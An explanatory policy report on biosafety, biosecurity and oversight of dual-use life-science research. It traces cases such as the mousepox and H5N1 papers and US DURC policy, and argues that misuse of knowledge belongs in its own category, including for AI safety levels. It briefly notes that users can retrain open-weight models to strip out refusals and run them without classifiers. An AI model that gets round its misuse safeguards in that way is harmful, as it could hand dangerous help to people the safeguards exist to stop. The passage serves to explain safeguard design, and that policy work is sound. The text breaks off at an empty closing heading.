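# Misuse of knowledge as a third category beside biosafety and biosecurity, and its use for AI safety levels

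## What do biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research oversight each protect against?

Biosafety protects against accidents in laboratories that handle dangerous microorganisms, such as a worker catching an infection and carrying it out of the building. Biosecurity developed as protection against theft, such as someone stealing a culture. Oversight of dual-use research came later, to deal with legitimate research whose results someone could use to cause harm, for example by copying a method from a published paper. The World Health Organization (WHO) has tried to bring the three together in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), which treats them as pillars of a single task, biorisk management.

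The distinction is now useful outside biology. Anthropic, a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), modelled the "AI safety levels" for its systems on laboratory biosafety levels. An AI model can give a user dangerous knowledge even when nothing has leaked and nobody has broken in.

### An influenza laboratory

A laboratory that studies how influenza viruses gain the ability to spread through the air might store strains of H5N1, a bird influenza that occasionally infects people, and a reconstructed copy of the 1918 pandemic virus.

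WHO defines biosafety as the containment measures and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release. For example, a researcher might drop a flask of live virus, breathe in the spray, go home before symptoms appear, and infect their household and then others in the town. The hazard is the virus, and the actor is a competent person who made a mistake. To prevent such infections and stop them spreading, laboratories use ventilated cabinets that draw air away from the worker, respirators, filtered exhaust, training, and medical checks after an exposure. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), a policy review from the Michael E. DeBakey Institute at Texas A&M University, cites a 2009 release of plague at the University of Chicago that led to one death.

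Now suppose the flask stays on the bench, but an employee with a grudge steals a vial of the same virus from the freezer. The cabinet and respirator don't help, because they protect workers from exposure and don't prevent theft. The theft is deliberate, and to cause harm the thief must also keep the virus alive, grow more of it and release it. The usual controls are locks, inventories, alarms and background checks. As an example of intentional release, the Michael E. DeBakey Institute cites the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people.

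Finally, the laboratory publishes a paper on the genetic changes that let its virus spread through the air, and a reader in another country makes the same changes. No virus has escaped from the laboratory or been stolen. The hazard is information, and the person using it is someone the laboratory has never met. *Office of Biotechnology Activities; Recombinant DNA Research* (2013), a notice from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes real research of this kind: two NIH-funded studies published in 2012 examined genetic changes that would allow highly pathogenic H5N1 viruses to spread by respiratory droplets. The notice changed NIH's guidelines for laboratories that work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. Such guidelines can make the next experiment safer for the people who run it and for their neighbours, but they do not bind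 a reader of the two papers who works outside NIH's authority.

The obstacles for such a reader are mostly getting the skill, equipment and virus, and the original laboratory controls none of these. Any control has to come earlier, when a funder or institution reviews a proposal or a journal decides what to print. Reviewers look above all for dual-use research of concern (DURC), which WHO describes as research with peaceful aims that someone could easily misapply to do harm with little or no modification. Such review is a much looser control than a lock. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), no international standard exists for weighing the risks of dual-use research against its benefits, and the journals that check manuscripts for such risks do so voluntarily and inconsistently.

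Knowledge misuse is harm that someone does with information or methods from legitimate work, without stealing any material. It is a third path to harm, beside those that biosafety and biosecurity address, and dealing with one path does not by itself deal with the others. A single experiment can open all three. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) makes nearly the same point about what it calls high-consequence research, which is open both to malicious use and to unintentional exposure or release.

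### Biosafety levels and risk groups

The best-known tool of biosafety is a scale of four containment levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. The standard account of them in the United States is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish with the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and first issued in 1984. The manual is advisory, although its editors recognise that some people treat it as a regulation.

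Each biosafety level (BSL) adds precautions to those of the level below. At BSL-1, which suits well-understood organisms that do not make healthy adults ill, people work on an open bench and wash their hands. BSL-2 adds restricted access, warning signs and a ventilated safety cabinet for procedures likely to produce splashes or a fine airborne spray. At BSL-3, people handle the live organism only inside such a cabinet, and the building's ventilation draws air inward so that nothing drifts out into the corridor. BSL-4 is for the most dangerous work. According to a North Dakota State University chart based on the manual's previous edition, BSL-4 staff change clothes before entering, shower before leaving and decontaminate everything that goes out. They use either sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, and the laboratory is in a separate building or an isolated zone.

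An organism has a risk group, which newcomers often mistake for a biosafety level. The risk group depends on how seriously the organism can harm an individual, how readily the disease could spread in the community, and whether a treatment or vaccine exists. UAB's *Risk Group Classification* (2018) lists the NIH definitions beside WHO's. Under the NIH definitions, Risk Group 1 agents are not associated with disease in healthy adults, and Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which treatment or prevention may be available, and Risk Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which neither is usually available.

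The biosafety level describes the precautions for a particular piece of work. According to a University of Illinois guide, risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to" biosafety levels. The trade magazine Lab Manager explains that a risk assessment determines the level, and that the same organism can need different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration.

Temple University's *Agent Summary* for avian influenza, for example, calls for BSL-2 practices with swabs and other field or clinical specimens that may contain the virus, and for BSL-3 when isolating, growing or manipulating the highly pathogenic H5, H7 and H9 strains. A culture may contain the same virus as a swab, but it contains far more of it, and the procedures give the virus more chances to get into the air. BSL-2 is enough for the ordinary human strains H1N1 and H3N2, according to Temple's *Agent Summary–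 Influenza Virus A (H1N1, H3N2 strains)*.

Neither scale takes an adversary into account. Virginia Tech's *Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels* explains that a risk group refers to the risk an agent poses to a healthy adult, so the classification doesn't depend on whether anyone would want to steal the agent.

### The Select Agent Program

In the United States, a separate set of legally binding rules covers that question. A "select agent" is an organism or toxin that the federal government has judged could pose a severe threat to public health, or to animals, plants or their products. The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the Department of Agriculture run jointly, regulates 63 agents and toxins and reviews the list at least every two years. Any facility that does research with them must register.

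The *Security* section of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, requires a registered laboratory to write a plan that protects its agents against unauthorised access, theft, loss and release. Only people the government has approved may have access, and a cleaner without approval needs an escort wherever the agents are within reach. Freezers and cabinets must be secure. When a lead scientist arrives or leaves, the laboratory must audit all of that scientist's long-term stock.

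For the agents that the government ranks highest, Tier 1, the plan has to go further:

- The laboratory assesses each person's suitability before granting access and keeps assessing it afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues.
- An intruder must face at least three barriers, and an alarm system must cover the registered rooms whenever they are empty.
- Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or else the barriers must hold an intruder up until they do.

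Laboratories check staff because locks and barriers do little to stop people who are allowed inside. Investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax attacks to a scientist with legitimate access to the bacterium at a US Army laboratory.

The program regulates material. The eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*, the list kept by the Department of Health and Human Services, includes whole organisms, toxins, and nucleic acids that can produce infectious forms of the listed viruses. A tube of such DNA or RNA is therefore a select agent, but the same sequence printed in a journal is not. The security section's provisions on information concern the systems and files inside the laboratory. For instance, staff must report the loss of a computer if it holds information that could help someone gain access to the agents. Nothing in the section limits what a registered laboratory may publish, so in the influenza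 example the rules cover the stolen vial in detail but do not restrict the published method.

### Why anthrax ranks high for theft and lower for accidents

Biosafety ranks organisms by the danger of an accident, and biosecurity ranks them by the danger of theft. *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, is a good test of whether the two rankings differ much. A laboratory accident with it is serious for the person exposed, but anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, and antibiotics and a vaccine exist. Laboratories handle diagnostic samples at BSL-2 and move to BSL-3, but not BSL-4, for large cultures or for work that could put the bacterium into the air.

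The rules against theft treat *B. anthracis* quite differently. The eCFR's *Overlap select agents and toxins*, which lists agents that threaten both people and animals, places it in Tier 1. It has been there since the tier began, as the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) shows. The reasons go back to an expert panel that, Occupational Health & Safety (2011) reported, scored 82 agents and toxins against 20 criteria and chose those able to cause mass casualties or devastating economic damage. The criteria included how communicable an agent was, how small a dose could infect, and whether anyone had shown an interest in making a weapon of it. Anthrax is hardly communicable, but it rates highly on the other criteria. The Government of Canada's *Bacillus anthracis* safety sheet notes that the bacterium forms dormant spores that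 withstand harsh conditions. These spores make it easier to store and mail than most pathogens.

Other agents require the strictest containment but not the strictest security. Lassa virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever, calls for BSL-4 but is a select agent outside Tier 1.

| Agent | Usual containment for laboratory cultures | Security status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| *Bacillus anthracis* | BSL-2 or BSL-3, depending on the work | Tier 1 select agent |
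| Ebola virus | BSL-4 | Tier 1 select agent |
| Lassa virus | BSL-4 | Select agent, not Tier 1 |
| Reconstructed 1918 influenza virus | BSL-3 with extra precautions | Select agent, not Tier 1 |
| Human influenza H1N1 and H3N2 | BSL-2 | Not a select agent |

The two orders are related. Ebola virus is at the top of both, as expected, since both take communicability and a low infectious dose into account. But anthrax and Lassa virus swap places, so no single number from one to four could represent both columns. Botulinum toxin is an even stronger example, because it is a Tier 1 agent although it cannot multiply or spread.

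The security and accident rankings differ because only the security ranking has to account for what a thief would want and could use. The security ranking also depends partly on history, because one of its criteria is past interest in using an agent as a weapon, so the 2001 anthrax letters raise anthrax's score. The reconstructed 1918 virus might kill far more people than anthrax if a thief released it. That may be a good argument for ranking the 1918 virus higher for security, but the two rankings would still use different criteria. The rules for foot-and-mouth disease virus are an extreme case. The virus infects livestock and very rarely affects people, but laboratories that hold it need a fourth barrier and an armed force on site that can respond within five minutes.

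### The narrow and the wide meaning of biosecurity

This report has so far used "biosecurity" in the narrow sense of protecting dangerous agents from theft, loss, diversion and deliberate release. The Michael E. DeBakey Institute uses it similarly, for systems that prevent the theft, loss or deliberate misuse of biological agents. Many writers use it more broadly. In UNC's *Biological Safety Manual*, for example, laboratory biosecurity also covers the misuse of technology and of research-related information. According to the manual, farmers use the word for protecting crops and animals, and in some countries it replaces "biosafety".

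WHO uses both meanings in its own publications. The foreword to its 2024 guidance describes biosecurity risks as the theft, misuse or intended release of biological material, but the glossary extends biosecurity to technology and information, and to the equipment, methods, skills and data involved in handling them. The 2022 framework already defined biosecurity broadly, including data, skills and information.

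Yet the two documents divide the field differently. In 2022 WHO gave biorisk management three pillars, one of which was the oversight of dual-use research. In 2024 WHO described "biological risk management" as an umbrella term for biosafety and laboratory biosecurity only. The later document still covers dual-use research, including its publication, but calls it high-consequence research and places it in guidance whose title is about biosecurity. A paper on airborne H5N1 would therefore come under the dual-use pillar in the first scheme and under biosecurity in the second.

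The 2022 scheme's definitions of biosecurity and dual-use research overlap awkwardly because both include information. One sensible reading is that biosecurity covers information the laboratory means to keep private, such as inventories, access codes and unpublished data, which an outsider would have to obtain without permission, while dual-use oversight covers results the laboratory means to share. However, WHO's glossary does not make this distinction, and the word "misuse" in its definition of biosecurity is broad enough to cover both.

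The path to harm separates the categories more reliably than intention does. Biosafety protects against an agent getting out by mistake, biosecurity against someone taking it, and dual-use research oversight against someone using knowledge that was never secured. Intention is a less reliable guide because, in the 2024 glossary, WHO counts a theft or loss that results from negligence as an accident, and says that biosecurity should prevent accidental as well as intentional unauthorised access.

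### Four terms from AI

Applying these distinctions to AI requires three terms. The *model weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that an AI model has learned in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and alter it. *Deployment* is when a developer makes a model available for use. Usually the weights stay on the developer's computers, and users send questions and receive answers over the internet. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download.

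A *misuse safeguard* is a measure that stops users of a deployed model from getting dangerous help. Developers may train the model to refuse certain requests, use separate programs called classifiers to screen questions and answers for dangerous content, or check who a user is before allowing access to sensitive functions. All of these work best while the developer keeps the weights private, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers and retrain it until it no longer refuses.

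## How did research policy come to treat knowledge as a hazard?

At the start of this century, the rules for dangerous biology dealt with accidents and theft. A scientist who worked safely and stored samples securely could publish almost any result. Over the next decade, officials in the United States became convinced by a handful of legal and well-meant experiments that a published result could be dangerous too. The government began reviewing some research for that reason in 2012. It revised its review policies several times and replaced them in July 2026.

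### The mousepox experiment

In the first of these experiments, a team in Australia wanted to control wild mice as pests by making them infertile with an engineered mousepox virus, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people. To strengthen the effect, the team added a gene for a protein that helps regulate the immune system. The altered virus killed 60 per cent of the mice it infected, even in a breed that normally resists mousepox, and it also killed vaccinated mice.

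The *Journal of Virology* published the result in February 2001. Critics feared that terrorists could use the same method to make a smallpox virus that overcame vaccination, and some thought the journal should have rejected the paper or at least cut its methods section. The researchers had asked colleagues whether to submit it, and the journal's reviewers and editors raised no concern about misuse. After the criticism, the editor-in-chief reviewed the decision to publish and stood by it.

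A committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink later took the editor's side in the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. The committee argued that the techniques and a similar experiment with a related virus had already been published. It also thought publication helped defenders, who now knew to look for this kind of change in an unusually severe outbreak and could work on treatments. A US restriction would have achieved little, since the team could have published in an Australian or European journal.

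The argument that the techniques were already in print is only partly convincing. The committee itself found the deaths of vaccinated mice somewhat surprising, so readers did learn from the paper that the approach works. Someone planning to misuse research may value that assurance more than the method. The argument about defenders is stronger because it holds even if the paper helped an attacker.

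The committee reasoned similarly about a team that had assembled infectious poliovirus from chemically made pieces of DNA. It pointed out that virologists had known since 1981 that live poliovirus could be made from a DNA copy, and that the new method was very laborious. A member of Congress had introduced a resolution criticising the work's publication in *Science*, but it did not pass.

### The Fink report and the NSABB

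In arms control, "dual use" describes goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (Revill, Husbands and Bowman, 2018) explains that the Fink report introduced a different meaning: research that scientists do for good purposes but that others could misuse.

The National Academies committee separated the risk that someone would steal dangerous agents from the risk that research results, knowledge or techniques would help someone create new ones. Congress had recently strengthened the select agent rules to prevent theft, and guidelines on genetic engineering covered accidents. But the committee found that these guidelines did not address the misuse of knowledge, and that no national or international body had the authority or responsibility to weigh that risk before an experiment began.

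To fill the gap, the committee named seven "experiments of concern", which informed scientists and doctors should discuss before anyone carried them out or published them in full detail. They were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- help a pathogen spread more easily;
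- change which species a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee proposed that the reviews use a system built to prevent accidents. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar on the risks of gene splicing, NIH had issued safety guidelines, and about 400 institutions now had a biosafety committee registered under them. The Fink committee wanted these local committees to consider misuse as well and refer difficult cases to a national committee at NIH. It preferred early review because scientists discuss their work with colleagues and at conferences long before they submit a paper. It also recognised that the biosafety committees might need new expertise.

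The committee left the review of papers to scientists and journals. It endorsed a 1985 presidential directive under which the results of fundamental research should stay as unrestricted as possible, and the government should classify whatever it needs to control. It opposed an intermediate label of "sensitive but unclassified" because such a vague category might deter scientists from research on defences. Miller reported in *Scientists Brave New Bioterrorism World* that even this voluntary scheme could take away some of US life scientists' traditional freedom.

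The committee also proposed an advisory board to bring scientists and security experts together. The government created it in 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could only advise. At its first meeting, the NSABB (2005) heard a presentation on the experiments of concern. Later in 2005, it supported publication of the work that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus.

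### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 the board faced a harder case. H5N1 bird influenza had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it very rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied whether it could gain the ability to do so. Both used ferrets, which catch and spread influenza much as people do. Fouchier's team altered an H5N1 virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air between cages. Kawaoka's team combined H5N1 with the 2009 pandemic virus, and the hybrid also spread through the air.

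Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science*, Kawaoka's team submitted its own to *Nature*, and the US government asked the NSABB to review both. In December 2011 the government announced that the board had advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never before recommended holding back results.

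Health officials tracking H5N1 in Asia would still have needed the missing details, for instance to recognise dangerous mutations in samples from poultry. The government had no working system for sharing the full papers only with people who needed them. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers paused such experiments for a planned 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In February participants at a WHO meeting concluded that publishing the papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing them in part.

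The board met again at the end of March to consider revisions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The revised papers made clear that the viruses were less deadly than early accounts had implied. The ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air, for example, did not die. Members had also heard new evidence, some of it in a classified briefing. The majority concluded that the papers would not immediately enable misuse and that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that the organisers had tilted the meeting towards publication.

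The health secretary accepted the new advice, according to an NIH statement of 20 April 2012 listed in the NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods included. Before publication, Fouchier had to obtain an export licence from the Dutch government.

The board had different manuscripts and different evidence the second time, so its reversal does not prove that the first advice was wrong. The dispute supports the Fink committee's preference for early review, because by the time the board saw the papers, the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his at a conference.

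The government issued its first DURC policy on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting. It required federal agencies to review the research they funded for work of this kind. According to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, the policy was meant to reduce risks and to gather information for later policies. That June, Patterson (2012) used the H5N1 research as her case study in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a set of slides for university administrators.

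### The botulinum toxin paper

In 2013 researchers at California's public health department reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, from a baby with botulism. Botulism antitoxins work only against particular types, and the researchers' tests suggested that no available antitoxin would work well against this one. So they published the discovery in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until a treatment existed.

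Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin, and the sequence became public. Withholding the sequence was a reasonable precaution on the evidence available in 2013, but it made the original claim harder for outsiders to check.

Partial publication was easier for the botulinum toxin than for H5N1. The dangerous detail was a single sequence, and doctors could learn that the toxin existed without seeing the sequence. In the influenza papers, the mutations were both the dangerous detail and the information surveillance teams wanted. The toxin also fitted the 2012 policy poorly. Botulinum toxin was on the policy's list, but the listed experiments mostly involved altering a toxin, and the researchers had found a natural one.

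### How a DURC review worked

The 2012 policy gave duties to federal agencies. The U.S. Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) added duties for universities and other research institutions from September 2015. It defined DURC as life-science research that can reasonably be expected to produce findings, products or techniques that someone could misapply directly, creating a significant threat to public health, farming, the environment or national security, among other things. The threat also had to have "broad potential consequences".

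Suppose that a university laboratory proposed in 2016 to study how H5N1 spreads through the air. The review would have gone as follows:

1. **Agent list.** The lead scientist checked whether the project used any of 15 listed agents and toxins. Highly pathogenic bird influenza was one of them, so the scientist had to notify the university's review committee, which needed at least five members.
2. **Listed outcomes.** The committee considered whether the work might produce any of seven effects, such as making an agent more transmissible or defeating a vaccine. If not, the review ended there.
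3. **Definition.** If one of the effects was likely, the committee assessed the risks and decided whether the project met the definition of DURC. The university had 30 days to report its decision to the funding agency, even if the answer was no.
4. **Risk mitigation plan.** For a DURC project, the committee weighed risks against benefits and worked with the scientist and the agency on a plan to reduce the risks. The university had 90 days to submit a draft. The research was not to go ahead until the agency had approved the plan.
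5. **Communication plan.** The risk mitigation plan also covered how the researchers would share their results. This applied throughout the project, because scientists pass on findings in many ways before they publish.

The committee then reviewed the plan at least once a year. A university that broke the rules could lose funding for the project and for its other life-science research. If a plan could not reduce the risks enough, the 2012 policy allowed the funding agency to ask researchers to voluntarily cut parts of a paper, classify the research, or stop paying for it. DURC status alone did not mean that scientists should abandon the work or keep it secret.

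All 15 agents were select agents, so the government used a list designed to control dangerous material to decide which knowledge to review. Because mousepox virus was not on the list, the experiment that had started the debate would have dropped out of the review at the first step, even though defeating a vaccine was one of the seven effects.

The government knew that the scope was narrow. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) reported 18 public comments on widening it, of which 11 preferred to keep the scope as proposed or narrow it further. Two comments supported adding computer-based experiments. The government kept the short list because many institutions had never done such reviews, and it promised to reconsider later.

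### The policies of 2017 and 2024

The H5N1 experiments also raised fears of an accident. In October 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a separate framework, under which the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed proposals for research likely to create enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The framework dealt with both accidents and the misuse of knowledge.

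The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) was meant to replace all three earlier policies from May 2025. It put DURC in Category 1 and work on enhanced pandemic pathogens in Category 2. For Category 2, a department-level panel had to find, among other things, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The main changes to DURC review were these:

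| | 2014 policy | 2024 policy, Category 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 agents and toxins | All select agents, all Risk Group 4 pathogens and most of Risk Group 3 |
| Listed outcomes | Seven | Nine |
| Test for misuse | "directly misapplied" | "misapplied to do harm with no, or only minor, modification" |
| Size of the threat | Significant, with "broad potential consequences" | Significant, with "potential consequences" |
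| Funding agency's decision | Whether to approve the risk mitigation plan | Whether benefits justify risks, and whether to approve the plan |

Scientists would now flag possible DURC in the funding proposal, and the university would do its full review once the agency was considering paying for the work. If a project unexpectedly produced one of the listed outcomes, the scientist had to stop and report it.

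The 2024 policy offered only voluntary guidance for computational work, including work with artificial intelligence. It encouraged institutions to oversee research, from any funding source, that could produce computer models directly enabling the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new agent or toxin. It also encouraged them to consider whether the research should go ahead and how to share its results and data responsibly. The guidance was for institutions where scientists build such models, and it set no rules for screening the people who later use them.

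### How well the oversight worked

The reviews flagged very little research. When NIH first searched its grants in 2012, it reportedly identified about ten DURC projects among several hundred involving the listed agents. By early 2023, the Department of Health and Human Services had reviewed three projects under the 2017 framework. These numbers could mean that very dangerous research is rare, or that the definitions missed most of it.

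The NSABB favoured the second explanation. In a 2023 report it criticised the 2017 framework for covering only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, since a milder virus that spreads very easily can also kill many people. It recommended ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine development, and extending DURC review to any pathogen or toxin if the research was likely to produce a listed effect. The 2024 policy partly followed this advice. It lengthened the list of agents but still treated most surveillance and vaccine work as outside Category 2.

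Widening the scope made the rules harder to apply. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day workshop in October 2024 at which 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the new policy. The participants supported its aims but found it wordy and ambiguous. They didn't know what an inspection would involve. One asked whether a risk mitigation plan meant changing the organism, restricting publication or not doing the research at all. Several wanted real cases to show scientists. They also recognized that such rules are hard to write, because a list of agents is clear but may lead people to assume that anything missing from it is safe.

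Some of the complaints suggest the participants had misread the policy. One objected to the undefined phrase "directly misapplied", which was in the earlier definition but not the new one. Another worried about having to review routine changes to the host range of *E. coli*, but the policy covered such changes only in listed agents, which did not include ordinary laboratory *E. coli*. The policy may still be partly to blame, because if experienced biosafety staff misunderstood which experiments it covered, other scientists probably would too.

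The workshop is better evidence about how clear the policy was than about whether it improved safety. The organisers invited participants through professional networks, and the discussion took place seven months before the policy was due to take effect, so nobody could report how it worked in practice. The counts of flagged projects also do not show whether any review prevented harm.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump issued an executive order on biological research. Gillum and colleagues describe the policy as rescinded, but according to a notice on the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* web page of ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, agencies would revise or replace it.

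### The case for openness

Many scientists objected to treating knowledge as a hazard at all. Other researchers need a paper's methods to test its results, and without them must take the findings on trust. Secrecy can also hurt defenders more than attackers, because vaccine developers and public health laboratories are far more numerous than bioterrorists and need the same information. And restrictions in one country are easy to get around. The Fink committee counted well over 10,000 life-science journals worldwide and warned that US oversight would give little protection unless other countries adopted it.

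The committee accepted most of this but replied that openness does not excuse scientists from thinking about misuse. It held that biologists have a moral duty to take reasonable steps to avoid contributing to biological weapons, though nobody can expect them to guarantee that their results will never help someone make one. It wanted scientists and government agencies to warn each other about potential problems, which National Academies members preferred to banning whole areas of research. The DURC policies followed the same approach by requiring review before research began, when scientists might still be able to answer their question with a safer organism or a different design and have no results to censor.

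The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, written for Congress after the H5N1 dispute, set out options that included stricter controls, such as federal review of papers before publication and licences for the researchers who could do such experiments and see the results. According to the report, all of its options might reduce the number and quality of studies.

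The reply is a good answer to the charge of censorship, because DURC reviews covered a small part of biology and even the H5N1 papers appeared in full. It is less convincing for discoveries that nobody expects. The Australian team had no obvious reason to think that its contraceptive virus would kill vaccinated mice. The 2024 rules would have required a team that got such a surprising result to stop and report it, but by then the researchers would already have known the result.

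## Is misuse of knowledge separate from biosecurity?

A thief who steals a virus and a reader who copies a published method may want the same thing, so it seems natural to treat both as biosecurity problems and keep biosafety for accidents. That would leave two categories instead of three. WHO's 2024 guidance moved toward this two-category approach, and the United States did too in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the DURC policies, and its definition of biosecurity covers both information and misuse.

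The two categories of biosafety and biosecurity may be enough for estimating how likely an attack is. They are less helpful for preventing one, because measures that stop theft have little effect on someone who misuses what they have read.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011. It means a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The risk can exist even if nobody steals or leaks the information, and the person who does the harm need not be hostile.

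Bostrom described several ways information can be dangerous, and three fit the biological cases well. A data hazard is a specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a new botulinum toxin. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without the details, such as the mousepox finding that one added gene could defeat vaccination. An attention hazard arises when someone points out already public facts that few people had noticed.

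The Fink committee pointed out that the mousepox techniques were already in print. That is a good answer to the concern that publication released dangerous data, but a weaker answer to the concern that it drew attention to them. The differences also affect what censorship can achieve, since leaving the methods out of the H5N1 papers would have withheld the data but still released the idea that the virus could spread through the air between mammals.

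### Why locks do not stop readers

A laboratory that audits its freezer may notice a missing vial, but it may never notice that someone has copied a file, because the original is still there. Police can also sometimes recover a stolen vial, but nobody can take back what people have learned from a paper. One expert consulted for *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the policy research institute RAND, said that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even on a "need-to-know" basis.

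These two properties do not justify a separate category by themselves. Microbes also copy themselves, so a thief can take a drop from a culture, grow more, and leave every vial in place. A contagious virus is at least as hard to recall as a paper. An unpublished file is as easy to copy as a published one, yet protecting it is ordinary security work with passwords, encryption and staff checks.

A better argument is that everyone has permission to read a published paper. Locks, passwords and background checks keep out people without permission, so they cannot restrict who reads it.

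Biosecurity already deals with authorised people, such as the scientist whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax attacks. His employer knew who he was and could assess and supervise him, and he had no permission to send anthrax by post. Misuse of published knowledge is different because editors do not know who most of a journal's readers are, and those readers break no rule by reading. The laboratory can influence them only through its decisions about which experiments to do and what to publish.

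According to the RAND paper, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The group reportedly copied methods from articles in *Science* and other leading journals, built a rudimentary laboratory and began growing the bacterium, but never carried out the planned attack. The case is stronger evidence that terrorists read the scientific literature than that reading it is enough to carry out an attack.

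### RAND's disclosure framework

The working paper comes from RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and emerging technologies. The center needed a way to decide whether to publish its own findings. Much of what it produces is analysis, so it can create an information hazard in a project that involves no microbe at all. Its framework deals mainly with information, and it reaches beyond select agents to subjects such as artificial intelligence in biology. The review works as follows:

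1. **Before the project.** The lead researcher fills in a form, usually in under 30 minutes. It covers what dangerous information the project might produce, who could exploit it, how much harm they could do, and what benefits would be lost by withholding it.
2. **Early in the project.** Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint, the team completes a longer form. It includes four questions about the likelihood of misuse and four about its consequences, each scored from 1 to 5.
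3. **Scoring.** The team averages each set of answers and converts the averages into one score for likelihood and one for consequences.
4. **Risk matrix.** The two scores identify a cell in a five-by-five grid. The cell belongs to a risk group, and each group has a recommendation. Low-risk work can go ahead without restriction, riskier work may go ahead with limits on publication, and in rare cases the work stops.
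5. **Before publication.** The team repeats both forms, because the project may have produced something unexpected.

In the paper's example, a study scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, which puts it in the intermediate group. The recommendation is to do the research but publish the results without the methods or any sensitive datasets. Besides the scores, the center's leaders consider the written answers and the benefits, and they can consult outside experts.

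The grid is least reliable for unlikely catastrophes. The RAND paper warns that it can put a 0.01 per cent chance and a 1 per cent chance in the same band. If misuse of a result would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at the lower probability and 10,000 at the higher one. The paper therefore recommends calculating expected harm more directly for such cases, which are also the ones that worry people most about pandemics. These calculations will not help much, however, if nobody can say whether the chance is nearer to 0.01 or to 1 per cent.

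The framework gives some support both to treating misuse of knowledge as part of biosecurity and to treating it as separate. Its estimates of likelihood depend on threats, vulnerabilities and possible attackers, just as a security officer's would. But its main recommendations are about what to research and what to release, which the team must decide even if its computers are perfectly secure.

### The case for two categories

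Theft and misuse of knowledge both usually involve a hostile person, so risks could be divided simply by intent, with biosafety covering accidents and biosecurity covering deliberate harm. This division would also match how attackers work. Al-Qaeda needed both a method and a suitable strain of anthrax, so someone who assessed only the published methods, or only the security of the strains, would have misjudged the danger.

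WHO combines misuse of knowledge with biosecurity in the risk assessment template attached to its 2024 biosecurity guidance. Laboratories use a decision tree in the template to consider whether anyone could misuse research knowledge, such as data, methods or results. They can then consider staff, buildings, stocks and computers in the same assessment. Accident risks belong in a separate biosafety assessment, which a laboratory must also carry out or review if it identifies high-consequence research.

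However, the template's questions about controls are mostly about limiting access, for example with locked doors, background checks and restricted databases. For the highest risks, it recommends considering alternatives to the work. It has no question about how much of a result to publish, although the guidance covers publication elsewhere. A laboratory that relied on the template alone could identify a dangerous method, protect it during the research and then publish it in full.

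Intent is also an unreliable guide to knowledge misuse. Suppose a well-meaning laboratory repeats the H5N1 experiments from the published papers with worse equipment and infects a member of staff. A scheme based on intent would classify this as a biosafety failure, which is correct for the laboratory that had the accident. But biosafety measures at the laboratories that wrote the papers could not have prevented the infection, while leaving out the methods might have.

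### The July 2026 policy

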